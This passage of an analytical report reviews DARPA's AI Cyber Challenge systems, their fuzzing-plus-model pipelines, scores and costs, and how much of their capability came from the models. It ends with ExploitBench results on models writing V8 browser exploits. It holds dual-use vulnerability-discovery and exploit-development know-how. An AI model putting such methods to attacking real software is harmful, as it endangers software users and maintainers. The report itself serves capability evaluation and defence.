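Most later accounts treat the contest as a demonstration under artificial conditions. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of DARPA's second contest, contrasts the compiled DECREE programs of 2016 with the real open-source projects that DARPA used later. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), by the team that won the second contest, calls the first one a proof of concept "on a contrived computer architecture". But the processor was an ordinary x86 design, and DARPA had simplified the operating system instead.

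The programs were also small compared with a browser or a word processor, yet the best system exploited only 15 of 82. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in their code and partly to their method. Mechanical Phish could turn only a fixed set of four kinds of crash into exploits. Human experts often prepare a program's memory before triggering a flaw, but Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this.

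Building these systems took a lot of expert labour. ForAllSecure spent two years extending Mayhem for the contest, and the research behind it went back more than a decade. Shellphish needed only about three person-years, but it built on an analysis framework its lab had already been developing.

*The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) gives the most detailed account of adapting a competition system to ordinary software. Cyberdyne, built by Trail of Bits, didn't reach the final under its own name but did much of the bug-finding for Rubeus. The company could reuse most of it on Linux programs, but only after converting those programs to run on DECREE. The conversion required source code, and some programs could not be converted. Engineers also had to write fuzzing harnesses by hand, and to write one for a shared library they had to understand in detail how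 people use it.

Mozilla's fund for open-source security then paid for an audit of zlib, a compression library used in a huge range of software. Cyberdyne found no new memory-safety flaws. Goodman and Dinaburg had expected this because many people had already checked zlib. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Cyberdyne would do on less carefully tested code.

Mayhem did find flaws in less carefully tested code. In a separate study, Brumley and colleagues ran it on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and found 13,875 new bugs. For 250 of them, it produced exploits that would give an attacker a command line, at a cost of about $21 each. Brumley compares this with the $145,000 that one human hacker won in 2016 for attacks on three major browsers. Mayhem's exploits were much cheaper, but nothing suggests that it could have broken into a browser.

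ForAllSecure also reported a new flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The Pentagon later gave the company a $45 million contract to look for bugs in military software, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*. Brumley described the tool as a way to make human experts more productive, not to replace them.

The reply that this ability was narrow is therefore more convincing for exploit development than for vulnerability discovery. Mayhem could find thousands of flaws in ordinary software without a language model, but there is no sign that it or its rivals could attack well-defended targets. What these systems could analyze also depended on how much preparation people were willing to do. For Cyberdyne, people had to read documentation, adjust build settings and write short programs to call a library's functions. Language models can now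 do all of these tasks.

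## How the AI Cyber Challenge systems worked and what they found

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, let teams use language models and tested their systems on real-world software. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the 42 entrants to seven. In the final, which opened on 26 June 2025, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on calls to commercial models. Apart from those calls, the systems had almost no internet access.

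The fullest account comes from Zhang and colleagues, who had the code of all seven systems and the organisers' records. Many of these researchers belonged to the winning team, but the organisers and members of two other finalist teams also contributed to the account. They count 53 challenge projects, of which 48 were scored. Each was a copy of a real open-source program, usually with flaws that the organisers had planted. The scored projects came from 24 programs in C or Java, which ranged from 16,000 lines of code (libexif, which reads the data stored in photographs) to 4.9 million (the network analyser Wireshark).

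In 32 of the scored projects, the systems had six hours to find flaws that one change to the code had introduced or exposed. In the other 16, they had twelve hours to search the whole program. The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand, so that models would not have seen them in training.

All the programs were in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, so the scored projects came with build scripts and fuzzing harnesses. Cyberdyne's engineers had needed to prepare these by hand. The five projects without harnesses were not scored, so the scores provide almost no evidence of how well a system could do this preparation itself.

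### What earned points

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a flaw counted only if an input sent through one of the harnesses could crash the program. Systems could submit four kinds of work. A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. The third kind was an assessment of whether a report described a real flaw, which earned up to 1 point if correct. The organisers sent out 13 of these reports, written in the style of static analysis tools, which look for flaws in code without running it. Eight described real flaws. The fourth kind was a bundle, which linked a proof, a patch or a report about the same flaw. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points, and a wrong one could lose as many.

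Apart from bundles, submissions lost value over time, from full points at the start of a task to half at the end. A last-minute patch still earned 3 points, more than an immediate proof. An accuracy multiplier then scaled the total for each project:

```
project score = accuracy × (proofs + patches + report reviews + bundles)
```

A system lost almost none of its score on a project if 90% of its submissions were right, 6% if half were right, and 13% if 40% were right. These losses fit a score multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. Occasional guesses therefore had little effect on the score, but frequent guessing could lower it significantly. Theori, the company that came third, lost 16.3 points to the multiplier, more than the 8.7 points that separated it from second place.

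The organisers tested patches more strictly than the teams could themselves. They tried each patch against every team's proofs of the same flaw, so a patch that blocked only its own team's proof could fail. They then assessed each patch by hand.

These rules did not reward attacks on defended targets. A crash was enough, whereas in 2016 systems needed a working exploit. The crash was also often easier to trigger, because testers build sanitizers into the program, which are checks that stop it as soon as it does something like misuse memory. The systems also had the source code, and no defender was trying to keep them out. The results are therefore evidence about vulnerability discovery and repair, but very little evidence about exploit development. Both abilities that OpenAI lists under its High threshold involve exploitation or attack, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a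 system reached it.

### From suspicion to patch

Suppose an image library reads a length from a file, then copies that many bytes into a fixed-size buffer without checking that they fit. Most of the finalists' systems could find a flaw like this in two ways.

One method was fuzzing with help from a model. Six of the seven teams had a model prepare seeds, the inputs that a fuzzer starts from. The model read the fuzzing harness, worked out what sort of file the program expected, and usually wrote a short Python script to generate such files. If a program expects images, for example, a fuzzer that starts with valid ones gets past the early checks much sooner than one that starts with random bytes. In four of the systems, when the fuzzer stopped reaching new code, a model could also study the code it had not reached and write inputs for it.

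The other way was to let a model lead the search. It read the source code and listed places that looked wrong, such as the unchecked length. Most of these suspicions were false, so the system filtered the list. An agent then tried to write an input that would trigger each remaining suspected flaw. It could run each input and see the result, in some systems with a debugger. Three teams split this job between two agents, one to get the program to the suspicious line and another to make it crash there.

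Five teams used both fuzzers and AI agents and passed inputs between them. If an agent wrote an image that reached the faulty line of code without crashing the program, the fuzzer could use it as a seed. Theori (2025) sometimes saw its fuzzer use an agent's attempts to crash the program before the agent managed to.

Once an input had caused a crash, the system ran it again to confirm the crash and checked whether it already knew the flaw, because a fuzzer can produce hundreds of inputs that all trigger one mistake. Systems usually checked for duplicates by comparing stack traces, which list the functions that were running at the time of the crash. This method could also treat separate flaws as one. One program had five flaws on different lines of a single function, and several systems could not tell them apart. Kim and colleagues, whose logs were incomplete, report that Atlantis, the winning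 system, generated 1,003 proofs, of which 118 passed the organisers' checks. Atlantis received credit for 43 flaws.

The system then had to find the cause, since a program can crash far from the mistake. Four teams gave this job to a separate component. A model then wrote a patch, perhaps one that rejected any length too large for the space. The system rebuilt the program with the patch and reran the proof to see whether it still caused a crash. All the systems except BugBuster also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model usually got the result and tried again. If everything passed, the system submitted the patch and bundled it with the proof.

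These checks missed a fair number of bad patches. Even the top two teams had 16% and 21% of their counted patches rejected. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the team behind Atlantis later reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. A typical bad patch stops the crash without fixing its cause. For example, Zhang and colleagues saw patching agents handle an infinite loop by limiting it to a fixed number of repeats.

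### Four ways to divide the work

The finalists disagreed about how much of this work to give to models. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built a system called Atlantis that ran many methods side by side instead of choosing one, on the theory that each would find something the others missed. For both C and Java programs, Atlantis ran a bug-finding module that could handle several languages alongside one designed for the program's own language. The C module alone combined three general-purpose fuzzers. Eight patching agents with different designs worked on repairs, and Atlantis stopped when any of them produced a valid patch.

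Atlantis also had a manager for each challenge project, which divided that project's share of the money among the modules. Most of the model budget went to finding flaws and about a quarter to patching. Each project had its own machines, so a failure on one would not stop the others. The multi-language module produced 84 of the 118 accepted proofs, which suggests that the modules contributed very unequally. Team Atlanta was the only finalist to deploy a model it had trained further itself. This small model, based on Meta's Llama, picked out relevant code for one of the patching agents.

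Trail of Bits gave models a much smaller role in its system, Buttercup. Its engineers broke the job into fixed steps and used a model only where conventional tools did badly. Models wrote seeds and inputs for the fuzzers, and four agents handled patching in a set order. One found the cause, one chose a strategy, one wrote the patch, and one studied failures and suggested corrections. Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it believed that mid-tier models would be good enough if each step was small and well defined. Mid-tier models were also cheap enough to use heavily. Buttercup sent its models 12.8 billion tokens, about three times as many as Atlantis, yet the tokens cost less in total.

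Theori's RoboDuck relied primarily on models and used fuzzing mainly as a backup, although some of its builders knew conventional techniques well from working on Mayhem, the 2016 winner. They expected a system designed around models to improve as the models did, with no further work on the scaffold, which is close to the worry behind premise 3.

RoboDuck's main problem was false alarms. It ran a conventional static analyser on C programs, and about 99.9% of the warnings were false. Models also read the code and reported possible bugs. To filter all these reports, a model first scored each one, at about $0.001 per report. At most the top 20% then went to an agent that could browse the code, at about $0.50 per report. Filtering 10,000 reports this way would cost at most about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for sending them all to the agent. Reports that passed this check went to agents running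 on three different models, which worked in parallel until one wrote a successful proof. Other agents started on the patch at the same time.

Theori's claim that RoboDuck was the only finalist with a full process for producing proofs without fuzzing or symbolic execution seems too strong. Zhang and colleagues found that five of the seven systems had agents that wrote proofs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison based on interviews with the teams, estimated that the FuzzingBrain system got about 90% of its proofs directly from models.

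BugBuster, built by 42-b3yond-6ug, a team from five universities, took the opposite approach. lkmidas (2025), one of its main developers, explains in *Two-year Recap* that the team decided to favour simple, stable methods over new ones after scoring nothing on one or two semifinal tasks because the programs would not build. BugBuster used three kinds of fuzzer, and no model searched the code for flaws. Models wrote seeds and patches and judged static-analysis reports. For an unfamiliar program, a model could also choose inputs from a library that the team had collected from old, public flaws.

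Submitting two patches for the same flaw reduced accuracy, so BugBuster checked for duplicates, without using an AI model. It tested the patch for each flaw against the proofs for the others. If two patches each blocked the other's proof, BugBuster treated the two flaws as one and submitted a single patch.

### Scores and costs

Atlantis won by a wide margin. The table's flaw counts and spending figures come from Kim and colleagues. Its patch counts are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues' study.

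| System | Team | Score | Flaws found | Correct patches | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
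| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $700 | $7,100 |

The scores are a poor guide to how good each system was at finding flaws. BugBuster found only two fewer than Atlantis but came sixth, mostly because a fault in its submission code lost it points for patches. It spent 3% of its money on models, compared with 53% for Buttercup, which found 13 fewer flaws than BugBuster. A model call that costs a few cents can still provide the seed that a fuzzer needs, but these figures make it hard to argue that a system needed to use models heavily to find many of these flaws.

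Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They spent $359,000, including $82,000 on models, according to *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Carney's slides for the award ceremony. The team figures in the table add up to slightly less, but by either total, more than three quarters of the money went on ordinary computing.

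DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, meaning a correct proof, patch, report review or bundle. This figure is hard to reproduce. At that rate, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 once duplicates are removed, or more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates; Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it stopped working.

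The cost per flaw is probably more useful. Excluding Lacrosse, it ranged from about $900 for RoboDuck to $2,700 for FuzzingBrain. DARPA compared its own figure with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the largest bounties usually go to people who show that they can do real damage, which the competition did not require. The running costs also exclude development. Each finalist had received $2 million to improve its system over the following year, according to Trail of Bits (2025).

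### Why the published counts differ

At the award ceremony, DARPA announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%. The organisers later reduced the count of planted flaws to 63, which raised the share found to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's corrected announcement describes it as a share of those the teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they identified. Kim and colleagues wrote their report before they learned of the change, so it uses 70.

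The 86% is a combined result for seven systems, and no single system came close to it. Atlantis found 43 flaws, which would be 68% of the 63 planted flaws if the organisers had planted all 43, but they probably hadn't. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), by the FuzzingBrain team, includes six zero-days in the team's total of 28, so the team counts in the table seem to mix real flaws with planted ones.

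Estimates of how many real flaws the systems found have risen. DARPA first reported 18, six in C and 12 in Java programs, along with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, an account from the nonprofit that coordinated reports to the maintainers, gives 27. The security firm Ada Logics confirmed that all 27 were real bugs by reproducing them.

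Not all 27 were zero-days, or even security flaws. OSS-Fuzz had already found one that the maintainers had not yet fixed, and other code changes had removed some by the time Ada Logics looked. Some were not security problems by the project's own definition. For example, Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tells its users to expect any type of exception when it processes a file, so its maintainers don't treat an input that only causes an exception as a security flaw. A crash could therefore earn full points in the contest and still be of no use to an attacker.

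### What happened to the systems afterwards

Any team that accepted prize money had to publish its system, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*. Four teams did so on the day of the results, and the other three were due to follow within weeks. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven systems, along with the scoring software and SHERPA, a tool that writes fuzzing harnesses.

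*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the systems, although their code was public, were still largely unusable outside their original teams more than six months after the contest. The teams had built them for a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down, and Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Some teams produced versions for a single computer, including Trail of Bits, whose version of Buttercup runs on a laptop. But nobody could easily combine the fuzzer from one system with the patcher from another.

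Chin and colleagues built the OSS-CRS framework to solve both problems. It runs on one machine, caps what each system can spend on models, and lets several systems exchange seeds, proofs and patches. Moving three of Atlantis's bug-finding modules into it took between one and just over four days of work per module. They left out Atlantis's symbolic execution, which caused compatibility problems and had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest. Symbolic execution had contributed far more to Mayhem, though the two teams measured its contribution differently.

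The slimmed-down Atlantis then searched eight open-source projects, using 16 processor cores, a day of running time and $50 of model calls for each. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. By the time Chin and colleagues published, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed one more. So at least some of Atlantis's capability did not depend on a contest-sized budget.

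The total for OSS-CRS had risen to 25 flaws in 16 projects by April 2026, when the Open Source Security Foundation began hosting it. The foundation also hosts FuzzingBrain and has set up a group to help maintainers use such systems. FuzzingBrain has found the most flaws since the contest, with 62 in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of these and fixed 36 by the time of Woeste's account. The BugBuster team reported 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components, and 10 zero-days in other software. Woeste doesn't say which models these systems used or how long they ran, so the totals can't show whether the systems have improved since the contest.

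OSS-CRS also makes it easy to change the model. Each system's code refers to a model by a general name, and whoever runs the system sets which model that name refers to in a settings file. They can switch to another company's model without changing the code, so anyone can run a scaffold from 2025 with a model released a year later. Because the code is public, an AI developer could also run a scaffold with a new model before releasing it.

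## How much of the competition result came from the language models

All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used language models, and between them they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws. This doesn't show how many they would have found without the models, which Zhang and colleagues tried to work out for each flaw. The competition's logs often didn't show whether a system had missed a flaw because the flaw was too hard or because something in the system had broken. The researchers therefore ran simple, standard techniques on every flaw under laboratory conditions and compared the results with those of the full systems.

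For discovery, the standard technique was fuzzing without a language model. The researchers ran a fuzzer three times on each fuzzing harness that led to a planted flaw, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per run, and counted a flaw as found if any run found it. For repair, they used two AI agents, Claude Code and the minimal MultiRetrieval, which searches the code and writes a patch. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the finalists could also use, and both started with a working proof of vulnerability for each flaw. Two experts then checked by hand the patches that passed every automatic test.

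Only the discovery half of this experiment tests a technique that uses no language model. The repair half compares a simple use of a model with more elaborate ones.

### Finding flaws

Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws, so more than half needed no language model. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The Java programs often took inputs in strict formats such as XML, and random changes tend to break such inputs. Many of their flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers handle those flaws badly. The ready-made starting inputs for Java were also worse than those for C.

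The C figure partly reflects the organisers' choices. They intended the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks mainly to test patching and the handling of duplicates, so most of them were easy to find. Those three programs contained 21 of the 40 C flaws.

Six of the full systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Together they found 22 of these (8 in C and 14 in Java), about 40% of all the flaws the finalists found. Zhang and colleagues credit this gain largely to the models. Models were the most common addition to ordinary fuzzing, and three of the systems (Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain) consisted of little else.

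The kinds of flaws found also suggest that the models contributed to the result. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where the system received a recent change to the code, and a model could read the change and write an input aimed at it. Two systems had fuzzers designed to steer towards particular lines of code, but in these tasks they found no flaws that the others missed. In another case, the program decompressed its input before reaching the faulty code. Random changes to compressed data usually produce garbage, but a model can write a script that compresses whatever content it needs. The models also had limits, since every system missed two flaws in curl that required working through several steps of encryption or similar scrambling.

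BugBuster makes it less certain how much credit the models deserve. It must be one of the six systems, because the seventh, Lacrosse, found only one flaw in total. BugBuster relied mainly on conventional tools, though models also wrote seeds for it, so some of its advantage over a single fuzzer probably came from those tools. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a longer run, a different fuzzer or better starting inputs might have found more than 34 flaws, which would leave less of the systems' advantage to credit to the models.

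A larger gap is that the comparison included fuzzing without a model but not a model without fuzzing, so we can't tell how many of the 34 flaws a simple AI agent would also have found. If it would have found most of them, a model could often have done the fuzzers' work. It would therefore be a mistake to credit conventional software with finding 34 flaws and the models with finding 22.

### Repairing flaws

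MultiRetrieval correctly fixed 31 of the 63 flaws and Claude Code fixed 33. Together they fixed 36 different flaws. The seven full systems together fixed 43, including 16 that neither agent fixed, but they failed to fix 9 that at least one agent did. Atlantis alone produced 31 correct patches, about as many as either agent. But the agents had a large advantage because they received a proof for every flaw, while Atlantis had to find the flaws first.

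The better full systems submitted a smaller share of bad patches. Among patches that had passed every automatic check, the experts rejected 16% of Atlantis's and 21% of Buttercup's, compared with 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of MultiRetrieval's. One patch rejected from the latter two stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges. Zhang and colleagues link higher accuracy to extra checks around the model, such as testing each patch against several proofs or fuzzing the patched program.

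That explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the simple agents, because they attempted all 63 flaws. The full systems mostly worked on flaws they had already found and could choose which patches to submit. A more elaborate scaffold also didn't guarantee accuracy. RoboDuck had 68% of its counted patches rejected and FuzzingBrain 77%, mostly because each submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two tasks.

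Language models contributed more to the scores by fixing vulnerabilities than by finding them. Every finalist used them to write patches. Patches, and the bundles that almost always included one, earned about 68% of the seven teams' points, while proofs of vulnerability earned 29%. The 2016 systems patched programs without language models, but none of the 2025 finalists relied on that approach.

### Reliability and capability

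Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether each system kept working. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and Atlantis scored in all of them. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, but Buttercup scored little after the third phase and RoboDuck scored little after the fourth. Lacrosse broke down when the machine that scheduled its work ran out of memory.

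Wireshark, which appeared in the third phase, was the most likely cause of Buttercup's and RoboDuck's trouble. Each of its 47 fuzzing harnesses takes up about 20.9 GB once built, or roughly 1 TB in total, which can fill the disks of a system that doesn't manage its space carefully. This is only a hypothesis, because the teams shared just part of their logs with the organisers. Atlantis also had failures, and silently made no progress on the Java tasks based on Apache POI.

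Other systems found flaws but lost them because their procedures differed slightly from the organisers'. One flaw in systemd crashed the program only on its second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran the input for this flaw once, saw no crash and threw away a valid proof.

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path to avoid patching fuzzing harnesses by mistake. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in project names in a test, so Atlantis would have refused to patch anything in those projects. The team fixed the code and later learned that the real tasks didn't use such names. If they had, and the team hadn't fixed the code, Atlantis could have lost most of its score, since patches and bundles earned 78% of it.

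Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that ran their standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. On a rough calculation, this seems realistic. At Atlantis's average rates, proofs for 34 flaws would earn about 63 points, and correct patches and bundles for 16 of those flaws would be enough to pass RoboDuck's 210.7 points and take third place. The laboratory agents fixed more than half of the flaws, so 16 out of 34 seems achievable. But a real competitor wouldn't have known which harnesses led to planted flaws, and would have had to spread its computing over many more harnesses.

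The imagined system would still need a model to write its patches, so this finding does not show that models were unnecessary. The system could do without most of the complex software that the finalists had built around their models, as long as the simple version kept running.

Whether uptime should count towards a capability threshold depends on what the threshold describes. The contest rules prohibited human help, so a full disk could end a team's chances, whereas an attacker could free some space and restart. An uplift threshold should therefore not treat a system as less dangerous because it sometimes needs restarting. It should measure what the system can do while it works, which the competition's scores understate. Similarly, Carney, who ran the competition for DARPA, said in the agency's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that the scoreboard was "not an accurate representation of their potential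 or even capability today".

Reliability matters more for a threshold on autonomous attack. If the threshold requires an AI to carry out a long operation with no human involved, a system that breaks down halfway hasn't reached it. But if it broke down because a server ran out of memory, rather than because the model lost track of its goal after ten hours, an engineer may be able to fix the problem in an afternoon. The failure is then weak evidence that the system will stay below the threshold for long. Evaluators should record such failures, then fix them and rerun the test.

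This distinction also affects premise 2. If reliability counts as capability, the final is strong evidence that much of the capability lies outside the model, because disk management and scheduling decided so many of the rankings. If it doesn't, the main evidence is the flaws that fuzzing found without a model and the gains from checking patches more carefully.

### Spending on models and what the teams said

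The teams' spending seems to support the view that the models contributed substantially to the result. The teams ranked almost the same by spending on models as by score, with only Theori and the FuzzingBrain team swapped. Trail of Bits, which came second in both, described models as "money well-spent".

However, spending on models had little relation to the number of flaws found. A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to 0 for no relation. If we exclude Lacrosse, which broke down early, spending on models has a rank correlation of 0.94 with score and about 0.1 with flaws found. These figures are crude because there were only six teams, but they fit the rest of the evidence. Models wrote the patches, patches earned most of the points, and BugBuster found 41 flaws with very little spending on models. Systems that stayed up also had more time to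 spend money, so stability may explain some of the link between spending and score.

The teams' statements support different conclusions. Tyler Nighswander, who led Theori's team, told reporters that RoboDuck would still function without its non-AI part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. This fits RoboDuck's model-led design. But he didn't say it would find as much, and its agents would still need their scaffold, including tools to search code and run programs. The remark is therefore better evidence that a system can work without fuzzing than that it can work without software around the model. In a separate article, Theori wrote that a system based on fuzzing, with models writing patches, could also be the foundation for a competitive entry.

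Team Atlanta concluded that "AI alone isn't enough". It had hoped to use existing program-analysis tools, but even the best ones couldn't handle software of this size without a lot of extra engineering. The team also reported that small models such as GPT-4o mini often did better at its tasks than larger ones, including models designed to reason at length. It didn't publish a comparison, and the observation may apply only to the narrow jobs that Atlantis gave its agents. But if the observation is right, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its usefulness inside Atlantis.

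Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, told DARPA's podcast that competitors had expected traditional program analysis to win, but came to see during it that AI had "a ton to add". They were experts in the traditional tools, so their change of view is some evidence that AI helped, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

### From 37% to 86%

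The contest's most quoted sign of progress is the improvement between its two rounds. In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. A year later, the finalists found 86% and patched 68%, and the average time to a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. Commercial models improved a lot in that year, but the organisers also changed much of the contest, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

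We identified the main changes by comparing DARPA (2024), DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) and Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) with the rules and results of the final.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 | 54 of 63 |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 | 43 of 63 |
| Systems | Nearly 40 | 7 |
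| Programs | 5 | 24 |
| Time per task | 4 hours | 6 or 12 hours |
| Limit on model spending | $100 per task | $50,000 per team, or about $940 per task |
| Computing | Three machines with 64 virtual cores each | Up to $85,000 of cloud computing, which each team managed itself |
| Models a team had trained itself | Banned | Allowed |
| Needed to score for finding a flaw | Crashing input, the code change that caused the flaw, and the sanitizer that would catch it | Crashing input |
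| Patch without a proof | Not allowed | Allowed |

Some of these changes would have raised the success rate even if the systems had stayed the same. In the semifinal, a system got no credit for finding a flaw if it crashed the program but named the wrong code change, and no credit for repairing a flaw it could not trigger. Other changes made the final harder. In a third of the final's scored tasks, the systems had to search a whole program, whereas in the semifinal they only had to examine recent code changes. Nearly 40 systems also contributed to the 37%, while only seven contributed to the 86%.

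The semifinal and final also used different programs. Of the five in the semifinal, only Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents, was among the 24 in the final. The Linux kernel was only in the semifinal. Theori calculated that using the cheapest model available in 2024 to read the kernel's source code once would have cost about $130, more than the entire budget for the task.

Not every team needed the larger budget. BugBuster spent about $21 per task on models in the final, well under the semifinal's limit of $100, though it also used about $730 of computing per task. The extra money probably mattered for teams that relied more on models. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) said before the final that the new budgets would allow more fuzzing, more testing of patches and a wider choice of models.

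Engineering improved as well. The finalists had another year of funded work and three unscored practice rounds to find faults. The models improved over the same period, but teams didn't always use the newest ones. According to Carney's slides, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released before the semifinal, was still one of the three models Team Atlanta used most in the final.

To separate these causes, someone would need to run the 2024 systems on the 2025 tasks, first with their original models and then with newer ones. No one appears to have done this. The rise from 37% to 86% shows that the whole effort produced much better results, but not how much of the gain came from the models.

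### What the final shows about premise 2

The final supports premise 2 for finding flaws in programs that already have fuzzing harnesses. Fuzzing without a model found more than half of the planted flaws, and BugBuster came close to Atlantis's total with models in a minor role. The support is weaker for repair, because every team depended on models to write patches, and a general coding agent fixed about half of the flaws when given a proof of each. The surrounding software helped with repair mainly by catching bad patches and keeping the system running. The contest did not test exploit development, so these results are not evidence about it.

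The models' share of the work has probably grown since then. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, citing the bug-finding results of Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. But they think conventional tools will remain useful, because models still make things up and give different answers to the same question.

The final could not directly measure how much the models contributed to the results, because each team chose its own scaffold and mixture of models. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the three most-used models for Trail of Bits, Theori, Shellphish and the BugBuster team, whose scores ranged from 105.0 to 219.4. This suggests that knowing a system uses a particular model does little to predict its score. But each team also used other models, and breakdowns and submission faults affected several scores.

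A better experiment would test several models in each of several scaffolds, repeating every combination on the same flaws with the same budget. It would also test fuzzing without a model, and a model with only the simplest tools. If the same model led by a similar margin in every scaffold, developers could reasonably rate models separately from systems. If the ranking changed between scaffolds, a model's rating would mean little unless developers also named the scaffold.

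Zhang and colleagues say the most accurate method would have been to move all the systems onto one platform and measure each technique there, but that this was too expensive for their study. The FuzzingBrain team has built a public leaderboard that ranks models on the competition's challenges. This ranking can show which model does best, but not whether a different scaffold would change the order.

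## Results when the scaffold is fixed and the model changes

Several tests from 2026 run different models in the same scaffold, which the AI Cyber Challenge didn't do. Most of them concern exploit development, and they are the best evidence against premise 2.

### Nine models against the same browser flaws

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Each model received V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it did not have to find the flaw itself. It had to write an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choice with V8's usual protections switched on. This is hard enough that Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who does it for any one of these flaws.

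All the models ran in the same plain scaffold with the same six tools. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Automatic checks recorded how far each attempt got. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage at least once. V8's sandbox is a barrier that keeps a flaw in the engine from exposing the rest of the program's memory.

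| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
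| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

The models differed moderately in how often they triggered a flaw, but far more in how often they turned one into a full exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 flaws across two versions of the test, and the other models none. In the second version, the scaffold also reminded models to keep going or to submit what they had. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley to verify.

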